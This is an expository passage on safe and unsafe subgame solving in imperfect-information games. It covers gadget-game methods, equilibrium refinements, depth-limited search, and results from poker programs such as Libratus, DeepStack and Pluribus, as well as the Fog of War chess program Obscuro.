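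In Coin Toss, Maxmargin still wastes effort by guarding equally against holders of heads and tails, although a holder with heads should have sold the coin for 0.5. Playing on with heads is worth 0 against the blueprint, so a holder who does so gives up 0.5. Brown and Sandholm call this a *gift*. Their *Reach* method lets the program add the gift to the limit for that information set. The limit for heads rises from 0 to 0.5, while the limit for tails stays at 0.5 because playing on was already the better choice there. With equal limits, Maxmargin has the program guess each side half the time, which makes playing on worth 0 with either side. The holder sells heads for 0.5 and plays tails for 0, so exploitability falls to 0.25.

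When there are several subgames, the program has to divide a gift among them. For example, after the holder plays on, chance might publicly send the players to one of two identical guessing subgames, each half the time. The blueprint guesses each side equally often, so playing heads is worth 0 and the gift is again 0.5. If the program solved only one subgame, it could let a holder with heads earn 1 there, because this would raise the average value of playing to just 0.5. Doing this in both subgames would make playing heads worth 1, and the holder would stop selling it. The program could instead add 0.5 in each subgame, which keeps the average at 0.5.

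A gift may also shrink when the program improves another part of the game. If selling leads to a subgame of its own, solving that subgame might lower the value of selling heads from 0.5 to 0.25, so the holder gives up less by playing on. To avoid relying on such gifts in their experiments, Brown and Sandholm counted only gifts from moves that end the game at once, such as folding.

### Replacing the limits with estimates

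All these methods base their limits on what the opponent could earn against the blueprint. If the blueprint is poor, the limits will be loose, and a poor strategy can satisfy them. The ideal limits would come from $\sigma^*$, the best strategy the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. In Coin Toss, these limits are 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. The only strategy that meets both is to guess heads a quarter of the time, so resolving with these limits finds the equilibrium.

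| Method in Coin Toss | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Resolving with blueprint values | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Resolving with equilibrium values | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

A program doesn't have the ideal limits, but it may be able to estimate them. Brown and Sandholm found that an abstraction can give good values even when its strategy is bad. In a shortened form of hold'em, the second player wins about 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand under perfect play. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game gave an estimate of 35, although its strategy for the first player could be beaten by 112 and its strategy for the second by 21.

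If no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$, Maxmargin solving produces a strategy $\sigma'$ with

$$\text{exp}(\sigma')\le \text{exp}(\sigma^*)+2\Delta$$

Brown and Sandholm proved this for games without private actions, in which players may hold secret cards but make all their moves in the open. One $\Delta$ arises because an estimate may be too low for any strategy to meet, so the solution may exceed it by up to $\Delta$. The other arises because the estimate may be too high by $\Delta$. If a program estimated the Coin Toss values as 0.4 and −0.3 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, $\Delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would allow an exploitability of 0.4. Maxmargin would find a strategy that guesses heads 32.5% of the time and has an exploitability of only 0.075.

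This guarantee compares the new strategy with the best available strategy instead of with the blueprint. It is much stronger than the guarantee from ordinary resolving if the estimates are accurate, but if they are poor, the new strategy may be worse than the blueprint. The program usually can't measure $\Delta$, because doing so requires the true values it is trying to estimate.

Strict limits also make less sense when they are based on estimates. Suppose the opponent's estimated values at two information sets are 1 and 10, and the program can choose between a strategy that lowers them to 0.99 and 9.99 and one that changes them to 1.01 and 0. A safe method has to choose the first, since the second exceeds a limit by 0.01. If the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, the second is probably better. Brown and Sandholm's *distributional* version treats each limit as a random quantity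 spread around the estimate. In its gadget game, the opponent sees the amount on offer before deciding whether to stop, but the program does not. The program can then exceed one limit slightly if doing so greatly lowers the opponent's value elsewhere.

### Results in poker

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on versions of no-limit hold'em small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Flop hold'em stops after the second round of betting and turn hold'em after the third, and both allow only a few bet sizes. The blueprints came from abstractions that grouped the situations in the last round into a limited number of buckets. Flop hold'em, for example, has 1,286,792 such situations for each sequence of bets, and the finest abstraction sorted them into 30,000 buckets. Each method then solved the last round without grouping any hands. The table gives exploitability in milli big blinds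 (thousandths of a big blind) per hand.

| Method | Small flop game, 30,000 buckets | Large flop game, 200 buckets | Large flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolve | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
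| Estimate | 2.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Reach-Estimate, distributional | 2.3 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

In eight of nine tests, unsafe solving cut the blueprint's exploitability by more than three quarters and did better than any method with a guarantee relative to the blueprint. In the ninth, it raised exploitability almost tenfold. That test used the 30,000-bucket blueprint, the best of the three for the large flop game. The failure could not have been predicted from the result with 2,000 buckets in the same game, where unsafe solving lowered exploitability from 165.2 to 38.2.

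The safe methods never made a blueprint worse, but in the turn game Resolve removed only about a quarter of the exploitability and Maxmargin about a third, while methods that used estimates removed almost four fifths. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, methods that used estimates did worse than Maxmargin until the researchers added gifts and random limits. The full combination beat unsafe solving in six of the nine tests and was never far behind it in absolute terms. It seems the best practical choice of those tested, though its safety depends on the quality of the estimates.

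Strictly safe gifts helped little because the program had to divide them among 1,755 different flops (sets of three face-up cards), and many of these subgames did not need their share. Giving each subgame the full gift lowered Reach-Maxmargin's exploitability in the turn game from 233.5 to 175.5, but weakened the safety guarantee. In one flop game, multiplying the safe gifts by about 1,000 gave the best result, while multiplying them by 100,000 made the strategy worse than using no gifts.

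### Choosing among the solutions of a gadget game

A gadget game usually has infinitely many equilibria, and a solver returns whichever one it happens to reach. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, January 2026) showed that these equilibria can perform very differently in the full game. In Coin Toss, a simple case, the solutions of the resolving gadget have exploitabilities from 0.25 to 0.5. The choice of equilibrium had seemed harmless for years because all of them have the same value in the gadget game.

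Another of their examples shows how this happens even with Maxmargin. Chance picks one of three equally likely rounds of matching pennies. In rounds 2 and 3, the program earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice and 0 otherwise. In round 1, it earns 1 more for every outcome except tails against heads, which still earns 0. The program can recognise round 1 but cannot tell rounds 2 and 3 apart. The opponent can recognise round 3 but cannot tell rounds 1 and 2 apart.

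In equilibrium, the program chooses heads two thirds of the time in round 1 and half the time in the others. A blueprint that is correct in rounds 2 and 3 but always chooses tails in round 1 has an exploitability of 4/9, which an opponent achieves by replying with heads. The limits in the gadget game come from this blueprint, so when the opponent is in round 1 or 2, stopping leaves the program with a very low payoff. The opponent can always stop there, and the program's choice in round 1 then has no effect on the gadget game's payoffs, so every choice is part of some solution, including the blueprint's mistake. The solutions therefore include both the equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0, and the blueprint, which still has an exploitability of 4/9 because in the real game nobody can stop and chance sends the players into round 1 a third of the time. The Maxmargin gadget also has both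 solutions, because the opponent prefers to start in round 3, where the program cannot improve.

Kubíček and colleagues fix this by requiring the opponent to enter the subgame from every information set with at least a tiny probability. The program's mistakes then lower its expected payoff wherever they occur. In the example, the program now chooses heads two thirds of the time in round 1. They call the result a *gadget game sequential equilibrium*, after sequential equilibrium, an older concept in game theory that requires players to act sensibly even in positions they don't expect to reach. A solver such as CFR needs only a small change at the gadget's extra moves. The strategy stays safe because the program still chooses among solutions of the gadget game.

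Kubíček and colleagues recommend taking the proportions of the tiny probabilities from the blueprint. The program then makes the same guess about the opponent as unsafe solving does, but uses it only to choose among strategies that are already safe. That guess doesn't always help. In Coin Toss, a holder who follows the blueprint plays on more often with heads than with tails, so the program picks the safe solution that guesses heads most often, with $h=3/4$ and $t=1/4$. It no longer forfeits, but its exploitability is still 0.5, because the holder who exploits it most plays on only with tails. If the tiny probabilities had favoured tails, the program would have guessed each side half the time and cut its exploitability to 0.25.

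The experiments used three games small enough for exact measurement: Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and a small game of Liar's dice. For each game, Kubíček and colleagues took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated 20 more at random. They solved every subgame after a fixed point in the game with 5,000 iterations of CFR, using tiny probabilities taken from the blueprint, equal tiny probabilities, or none. The refinement did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases to less than half that of an ordinary solution of the same gadget game.

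Resolving gained the most from using the blueprint's probabilities. When the blueprint was poor, this refined version performed about as well as unsafe solving. As the blueprints improved, unsafe solving became less reliable, while refined resolving remained safe. This fits the failure in the large flop game, where unsafe solving made only the finest blueprint much worse. The finest blueprints in Brown and Sandholm's other games did not have this problem. Nobody has yet reported whether the refinement brings similar gains in a game the size of Texas hold'em.

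Refined resolving beat Maxmargin in Leduc hold'em, which challenges the common view that Maxmargin is always better than resolving. Coin Toss illustrates a possible reason. Maxmargin's only solution in that game has an exploitability of 0.375, while resolving also allows the strategy that achieves 0.25. Maxmargin is designed to improve on the blueprint by the same amount everywhere, but if the blueprint's mistakes are uneven, the best strategy will improve on it more in some places than in others.

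For some blueprints, neither gadget allows any improvement. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always replies with rock. An opponent who chooses scissors earns −1 against it, and only always playing rock keeps that value from rising. Both gadget games therefore return the blueprint, which has the maximum exploitability of 1. Gifts can solve the problem in this case. The opponent could have won with paper, so choosing rock gives up 1 point and choosing scissors gives up 2. Adding these gifts raises the limits on the opponent's value from 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors to 1 for all three, and Maxmargin then plays each move a third of the time.

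## Repeated solving and cut-off search in Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus

Two obstacles keep the methods described so far from working in full-size poker. A gadget game takes its limits from the blueprint, which has no values for bets it leaves out. Early in a hand, the subgame is also far too large to solve to the end. *Nested solving* addresses the first problem and *depth-limited solving* the second.

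### Solving again after an unfamiliar bet

Suppose again that a blueprint covers bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips and the opponent bets 12,000. With nested solving, the program builds and solves a subgame that starts just after the 12,000 bet, instead of rounding the bet to 10,000 or 15,000. If the opponent later makes another bet that isn't in the model, the program does the same again, with its latest solution as the new blueprint.

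Brown and Sandholm set each hand's limit in the gadget game to the value of the opponent's best move that the blueprint covers. If a hand earns the opponent 300 chips by betting 10,000 and 400 by betting 15,000, its limit after the 12,000-chip bet is 400. A solution that keeps every hand at or below its limit gives the opponent no reason to prefer the 12,000-chip bet to the bets the blueprint covers.

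However, 12,000 may be the best bet with some hands, in which case no strategy can meet all the limits. The limits are therefore estimates, and the only guarantee is the $2\Delta$ bound from the previous section, which allows a result worse than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm found that a blueprint usually needs only a few near-optimal bets for the estimates to be close.

They tested this in a small version of flop hold'em with bets of half, three quarters or all of the pot. One player's model left out the middle size, and the other player could use all three. Neither model grouped any hands, so the missing bet was the only difference between them. The table compares *action translation*, which maps an unknown bet to a known one, with several kinds of nested solving. Some started the new subgame after the missing bet. Others started it one decision earlier, which takes more computation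 because the program also has to solve again for every other bet the opponent could have made.

| Response to the missing bet | Start of the new subgame | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Action translation | None | 1,465 |
| Resolve | After the bet | 150.2 |
| Maxmargin | After the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | After the bet | 119.1 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Before the bet | 149.2 |
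| Unsafe | Before the bet | 148.3 |

Leaving one bet size out of the blueprint was enough to make action translation disastrous, and every kind of nested solving removed about nine tenths of the damage. Unsafe solving has to start before the bet, because the blueprint doesn't include the probability of each hand making a bet that isn't in it. Safety contributed little here, since unsafe solving did as well as a safe method that started at the same point.

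### Libratus

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe how Libratus used nested solving. Its blueprint took about 3 million processor-core hours to compute. It distinguished every hand in the first two betting rounds, but sorted the 55 million situations in the third round into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million.

During play, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint in the first two rounds and rounded bets that weren't in the blueprint to one of the many sizes that were. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand without grouping any cards, and solved again after every bet by the opponent. Each game ran on 50 nodes of a supercomputer. Overnight, Libratus computed responses to three bet sizes that its opponents had used often and its blueprint handled poorly, and added those responses to the blueprint.

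In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. It won by 147 mbb per hand overall and finished ahead of each of them. Two years earlier, a program called Claudico had lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand. According to Schmid, Claudico combined an abstraction with unsafe solving late in the hand.

Against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, Libratus lost by 8 mbb per hand when it played its blueprint without search, with a margin of error of 15. With nested solving, it won by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28.

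The guarantee doesn't cover all of Libratus. Brown and Sandholm's theorem assumes accurate estimates and a safe method at every subgame, but Libratus used unsafe solving when a hand first reached the third round. They chose the unsafe method because it had performed well in medium-sized tests. Safe solving there would have required storing values for that round, making the blueprint about 50 times larger. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding of bets in the first two rounds.

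### Why one value per position is not enough

Libratus waited until the third betting round to start solving during play because it always solved to the end of the hand. A chess program instead stops searching early and estimates the value of each position it reaches. The same approach fails when information is hidden, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors moves first, in secret, and its search stops before the opponent's reply. At equilibrium the opponent replies at random, so rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0. These values are correct, but a search that uses them will rate every strategy equally and may choose rock every time, as unsafe solving could in the previous section.

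The value of rock depends on how often the program plays it. If the program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the opponent's best reply is paper, and rock, paper and scissors are then worth −1, 0 and 1 to the program. A search that kept these values fixed at 0 would miss this change.

### Letting the opponent choose a continuation

One solution, from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018), is to prepare several complete strategies for the rest of the game and let the opponent pick one when the search reaches its limit. The opponent must pick the same *continuation strategy* in all positions it cannot tell apart. The program then has to find a strategy that does well whichever continuation the opponent picks.

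In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's continuations might be to always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. If the program favoured rock, the opponent would pick the paper continuation, so the search settles on playing each move a third of the time.

If a search leaves out one of the opponent's continuations, it can solve its model exactly and still produce a strategy that is exploitable in the real game. In rock-paper-scissors, if the model lets the opponent choose only between always rock and always paper, the program's best strategy is to play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. It expects to win an average of 1/3 of a point per round. A real opponent could reply with scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors, and the program would lose an average of 2/3 of a point per round.

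Brown, Sandholm and Amos used the method in Modicum, a poker program that ran on a four-core processor and beat two leading earlier programs. Schmid notes that this way of evaluating positions is fast, but a programmer has to construct it by hand for each game and it has very limited guarantees.

Pluribus applied the idea to six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server. During play, Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round and searched in later rounds, using two processors. Where the search was cut off, each remaining player could choose among four continuations: the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, Pluribus won by an estimated 48 mbb per hand, with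 a standard error of 25. Pluribus has no guarantee comparable to those for two-player games, because with six players even an exact equilibrium strategy may lose.

### Values that depend on beliefs

DeepStack, which defeated professionals shortly before Libratus did, uses a different solution. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to estimate values from the public cards, the size of the pot and both players' *ranges*. A player's range is the probability of each hand they might hold, given the play so far. The networks output a separate value for every hand of each player.

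In rock-paper-scissors, such a network would receive the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for rock, paper and scissors and return the values −1, 0 and 1. DeepStack solves its subgames with a form of CFR, which changes the strategies on every pass, so it runs the network again each time with the new ranges. If the probability of rock is too high on one pass, the value of rock falls and CFR lowers its probability on later passes.

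Moravčík and colleagues trained the main network on ten million random situations from the start of the third betting round, which took more than 175 core-years to solve. They then used this network to help solve a million situations from the second round, and trained another network on the solutions. The ranges in these examples were random too, because CFR produces many strange strategies before it reaches a good one.

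DeepStack has no blueprint. Its method, *continual re-solving*, computes a strategy whenever it has to act, uses it for one move and throws it away. Between moves it keeps only its own range and a limit on the opponent's value for each hand, and updates them as follows:

1. After its own move, it takes new limits from the solution it has just computed and updates its range. For example, if it raises always with aces and half the time with sevens, a raise doubles the odds of aces relative to sevens.
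2. After a new public card, it takes the limits for that card from the last solution and removes hands that the card makes impossible.
3. After the opponent's move, it changes nothing.

The third rule works for the same reason as the limits in nested solving. An opponent who plays well takes the best available move, so the value before the move is at least as high as the value of whichever move the opponent makes. The old limit is therefore still valid, even after a bet that DeepStack never considered. DeepStack's own range also stays the same, because it depends only on DeepStack's moves and the cards.

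If the value estimates are off by less than $\epsilon$ and each search runs CFR for $T$ passes, Moravčík and colleagues prove that

$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. More passes shrink the second term, but no amount of search removes the first. Schmid shows this in Leduc hold'em and in a small chase game on a graph. The program looked only one step ahead and took its values from 10, 20 or 40 passes of CFR. More search lowered exploitability up to a point, after which only better values helped.

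The proof does not apply to DeepStack as it actually played. To act within about five seconds on a single graphics card, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. Moravčík and colleagues state that this restriction breaks the theorem's conditions. When DeepStack was first to act in a new betting round, it also estimated the opponent's range from its previous solution and, in nine cases out of ten, forced the opponent in the gadget game to enter with a hand drawn from that range. This speeds up solving but loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

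Thirty-three professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack in late 2016. DeepStack won by 492 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 220. A statistical method that removes much of the luck gave an estimate of 486, with a margin of 40. Eleven players finished all 3,000 of their hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals were not specialists in the two-player game and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. The win rates of DeepStack and Libratus are therefore not comparable.

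Two later systems learn belief-dependent values by playing against themselves, much as AlphaZero does. One is ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. Before play, ReBeL trains its network on the results of its own searches. During play, it searches from its current beliefs up to a cut-off and uses the network's values there. It beat Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had faced Libratus, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69.

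ReBeL does not use a gadget game, but there is a proof that its play approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. It stops each search at a randomly chosen pass of CFR and plays the strategy from that pass. If the network is accurate, its moves, averaged over the random choice, form a single near-equilibrium strategy. Schmid notes that this proof requires the searches during play to match those in training. It no longer applies if a user gives ReBeL more time or a deeper search for an important decision. The proof for continual re-solving needs only accurate values and enough passes, so it allows the amount of search to change.

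Student of Games, which Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues described in 2023, combines self-play with safe re-solving. Its search gradually adds promising continuations to the tree, somewhat like Monte Carlo tree search, and uses CFR to compute the strategy. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, two-player no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player. It beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, and a leading Scotland Yard program, but was much weaker than AlphaZero at Go. It has a guarantee similar to DeepStack's, that exploitability approaches zero as the values become more accurate and the search grows.

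### When good decisions do not add up

Exploitability as defined so far applies to a fixed strategy, but a program that searches has no such strategy written down. Its choices may depend on earlier games, random numbers or how much time it has. For example, a program that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, as an equilibrium strategy does, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every later round.

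Michal Šustr and colleagues, whose 2020 work Schmid presents, therefore define a standard for the whole program. A search algorithm $\Omega$ is *$\epsilon$-sound* if it does at least as well as a fixed strategy $\pi$ with exploitability of at most $\epsilon$, against every opponent $\Omega_2$ and over any number of games $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Omega,\Omega_2}[R_k]\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\Omega_2}[R_k]$$

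Here $R_k$ is the average payoff over the $k$ games. The program that cycles through its moves fails this test because it loses to the opponent who has spotted the pattern, while an equilibrium player would break even.

Šustr and colleagues call an algorithm *locally consistent* if its choice at each decision agrees with some equilibrium. In games without hidden information, this is enough for soundness if the equilibrium also prescribes good moves in positions that good players would never reach. With hidden information, a locally consistent algorithm can still be unsound. In the matching pennies example from the previous section, each of the two mismatched choices belonged to an equilibrium, so checking either one alone would reveal no error.

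Online Outcome Sampling, an actual search method, has this flaw. It samples ways the whole game could go, concentrating on those that pass through the current decision, and computes a strategy from them. With enough time, each search approaches an equilibrium, but searches at different decisions concentrate on different parts of the game, so they may approach different equilibria. Šustr and colleagues demonstrated the problem in matching pennies and in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, by steering the searches towards different equilibria. They then compared the exploitability of each search's complete strategy with that of the strategy the program followed.

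Safe re-solving prevents this because the limits tie each new solution to the earlier ones. In DeepStack, the limits for each decision come from the solution to the previous decision. The calculation is also deterministic, so in principle someone could run it for every situation, combine the results into one fixed strategy and measure its exploitability. Schmid did this for continual re-solving in the two small games. No-limit hold'em has far too many situations to do the same.

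### Match results and exploitability

Nobody has calculated the exploitability of Libratus or DeepStack in full no-limit hold'em. For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm report exact exploitability only for the smaller games, and match results for the full game. Its human opponents looked for weaknesses. Every evening they received records of the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded. They analysed these with software and outside help, and coordinated which bet sizes to try. The match was therefore a harder test than ordinary play, but the humans could not see the program's probabilities, and Libratus was repairing its blueprint every night.

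DeepStack faced a more direct test against *local best response*, the simple opponent of Lisý and Bowling that had won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from leading programs. It has access to the probability of every move that the program it plays against might make. It uses these probabilities to work out that program's range, then picks its own best move assuming nobody will bet again. In four tests with different sets of allowed moves, it lost between 383 and 775 mbb per hand to DeepStack.

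These results suggest that DeepStack lacks the obvious weaknesses of programs that translate bets. But when local best response loses, the lower bound it gives doesn't show how exploitable the program is. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search. Neither they nor Brown and Sandholm trained an attacker against their finished program, the way Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

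Match results don't show how exploitable a program is. When the programs Slumbot and Act1 played each other, they finished within 20 mbb per hand, too close to tell which was better. Yet local best response, at its most successful settings, won about 700 mbb per hand more from Slumbot than from Act1.

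## Search when the hidden possibilities are too many to list

Poker programs can list every hand an opponent might hold. In two-player Texas hold'em, a gadget game needs at most about 1.6 million starting positions. In Fog of War chess, by contrast, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that a player can face a billion possible positions, and that a gadget game might have to cover $10^{18}$. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements.

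Programs for these games either leave most possibilities out of the search or sample them from a neural network. Both approaches make it harder to guarantee that search won't make play worse.

### Leaving out distant possibilities

A subgame has to include some positions that the program can rule out. In one game of Fog of War chess, White used a bishop to capture on a square that Black defended. White's queen was elsewhere, but Black could not see it, and if it had been behind the bishop, Black might have lost a queen by recapturing. To find this bluff, White's search has to cover how Black would play if the queen were behind the bishop, even though White knows it isn't.

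The chain continues, because Black's decision depends on what Black thinks White knows, and so on. Following it to the end gives the *common-knowledge set*, which in poker is the same as the public state. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each reached after only two moves per side, that look unrelated but are connected by a chain of nine links and so belong to the same set.

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) introduced *knowledge-limited subgame solving*, which cuts this chain short. In its simplest form, the program looks for a new strategy only at the positions it considers possible and assumes that it will follow the blueprint everywhere else. It still has to account for other positions that the opponent might consider possible, but because its own play there is fixed, it can replace them with fixed payoffs. It drops all positions further along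 the chain.

Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100 before a round of matching pennies, and the payoffs depend on the number. The program cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on, while the opponent cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. These pairs overlap in a chain from 1 to 100, so the common-knowledge set contains all 100 numbers. If the number is 50, the program knows only that it is 50 or 51. From the program's point of view, the opponent may therefore know that the number is 49 or 50, or that it is 51 or 52. Knowledge-limited solving finds a new strategy for 50 and 51, adds fixed payoffs for 49 and 52, and ignores the other 96 numbers.

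### How separate corrections add up

A search that assumes the program follows the blueprint elsewhere is dangerous if the program searches there too. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with another version of matching pennies. Chance picks a number from 1 to 100, which has no effect on the payoffs, and shows it only to the program. Both players then choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is. An opponent who always chooses heads then earns 0.04 points per round on average.

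Now suppose the program searches when the number is 17. It treats its play at the other 99 numbers as fixed at 52% heads, so it can improve its overall balance by choosing tails more often at 17. Even choosing tails every time only lowers the average to about 51.5%, so it always chooses tails there. But the program makes the same correction at every other number. About four such corrections would have balanced the strategy, but because the program makes all 100, it always chooses tails and loses every round to an opponent who has noticed.

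Zhang and Sandholm give several conditions that rule this out. One is that the program writes each solution into the blueprint permanently but uses it only from the next game on. After about four corrections, the program would detect that its strategy was balanced and stop making corrections. If it used each solution immediately, it would play the correction for whichever number had just come up, which would bring back the original problem.

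Another approach is to choose at random, before play, information sets that the opponent can always tell apart, and to search only at those. How much this rule limits search depends on the game. In the last example, the opponent cannot tell any of the numbers apart, so the program could search at each number only 1% of the time. In the game with overlapping pairs, it could search at every other information set, and so at each set half the time. In chess, where nothing is hidden, it could search everywhere.

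If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, searching everywhere has a weaker guarantee. It produces what Zhang and Sandholm call an *affine equilibrium*, a weighted combination of equilibrium strategies in which the weights add up to one but may be negative. No equilibrium strategy of the opponent can beat it, so an opponent can exploit it only by playing a strategy that is itself exploitable. The guarantee doesn't carry over well to blueprints that are only close to equilibrium, as the example of the hundred numbers shows.

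In practice the problem seems rare. Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on ten small and medium-sized games, using blueprints with a deliberate, systematic flaw that should cause overcorrection. For instance, some blueprints had to make every available move with at least a certain probability. With payoffs scaled from −1 to 1, search lowered exploitability from 0.171 to 0.077 in a four-card version of Goofspiel and from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's dice. It raised exploitability only in the matching pennies game with overlapping pairs, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. All ten games are far smaller than Fog of War chess.

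### Obscuro

The 2021 work also produced a program for Fog of War chess, which lost 9–1 to the top-rated human. Its successor, Obscuro, is the subject of the 2026 paper. Before each move, Obscuro does the following:

1. It lists every position it could be in, which comes to about 17,000 on average. This is too many to analyse, so it starts from the positions in its previous search and, if there are fewer than 256, adds others at random.
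2. It builds a gadget game from these positions and from those that the opponent might consider possible. It drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that it has ruled that position out.
3. It runs a version of CFR while adding promising continuations to the tree. The chess program Stockfish supplies the value of each new position.
4. It chooses a move at random from at most three candidates.

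Unlike its predecessor, Obscuro can also change its own strategy at positions that only the opponent considers possible. In the bishop example, White can reconsider how to play with the queen behind the bishop, and so search further into the bluff. Obscuro scored 58% in 1,000 games against a version without this ability. Limiting the randomness of its moves had a larger effect. Obscuro scored 70% against a version that randomized more freely.

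| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Humans rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| Top-ranked human | 20 | 80% |

Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4, even though the player had a night between the two days of play to analyse the first ten games. It ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

These results come without a safety guarantee. It is unclear what a guarantee would compare, because Obscuro has no complete blueprint, only the result of its previous search, which covers part of the game. Stockfish also gives each position a single value, assuming that both players see the whole board, and a search that uses single values can go wrong even in rock-paper-scissors. Zhang and Sandholm argue that search should help most when the blueprint is poor, as a strategy left over from a shallow search usually is. They decided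 against a safe version of knowledge-limited solving that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, because it would have kept Obscuro close to a poor blueprint and stopped it from finding long bluffs.

### One more step of training

Obscuro still lists every position it could be in, which is impossible in Stratego. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, propose a search that makes one more training update during play instead of solving a subgame. A program that learns by playing against itself makes a long series of small updates to its strategy, each of which makes the more successful moves more likely. If those updates tend to improve the strategy, one more should too, and during play the program needs to compute it only for the current decision. Sokota and colleagues call a search *update equivalent* to a training method if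 it always plays as the strategy would after one more of that method's updates.

The search samples the hidden information, given what the program has seen. For each legal move, it continues the game from there with the blueprint playing both sides, and it averages the results. It then applies the update, which for two-player zero-sum games is

$$\pi'(a)\;\propto\;\bigl[\pi(a)\,e^{s\,q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha s}\bigr]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha s}}$$

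Here $\pi(a)$ is the blueprint's probability for move $a$, $q(a)$ is the move's average result and $s$ is the step size. The strategy $\rho$ is a fixed reference, called a *magnet*, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the update pulls towards it. Without this pull, repeated updates can cycle, even in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose a program plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and its samples suggest that its opponent is the earlier player who favors rock. Against that player, rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 1/4 and −1/4 points per round. If the magnet also plays each move a third of the time, and $s$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, a single step changes the program's probabilities to about 33%, 38% and 29%. Unsafe solving would have chosen paper every time. The single step earns only 0.02 points per round against this opponent, compared with 0.25 for unsafe solving, but its exploitability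 is 0.04 rather than 1.

Like unsafe solving, this search assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint, but the small step limits the damage if the assumption is wrong. With enough samples, the search provably matches the training update, so any guarantees for that update also apply to the search. For games in which all players share the same payoff, Sokota and colleagues prove that a small enough step never makes the result worse. They have no such proof for two-player zero-sum games, where they rely on experiments in which training with this update reliably approaches an equilibrium.

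They tested the method on two small games in which almost everything is hidden, versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe where players cannot see each other's moves. With a blueprint that moved at random and only 10 samples of the hidden information, search lowered a trained attacker's winnings, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe. These winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability. Ten million steps of ordinary training with the same update lowered them to 20 and 15, so the one extra step from search did not make up for a poor blueprint.

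### Ataraxos

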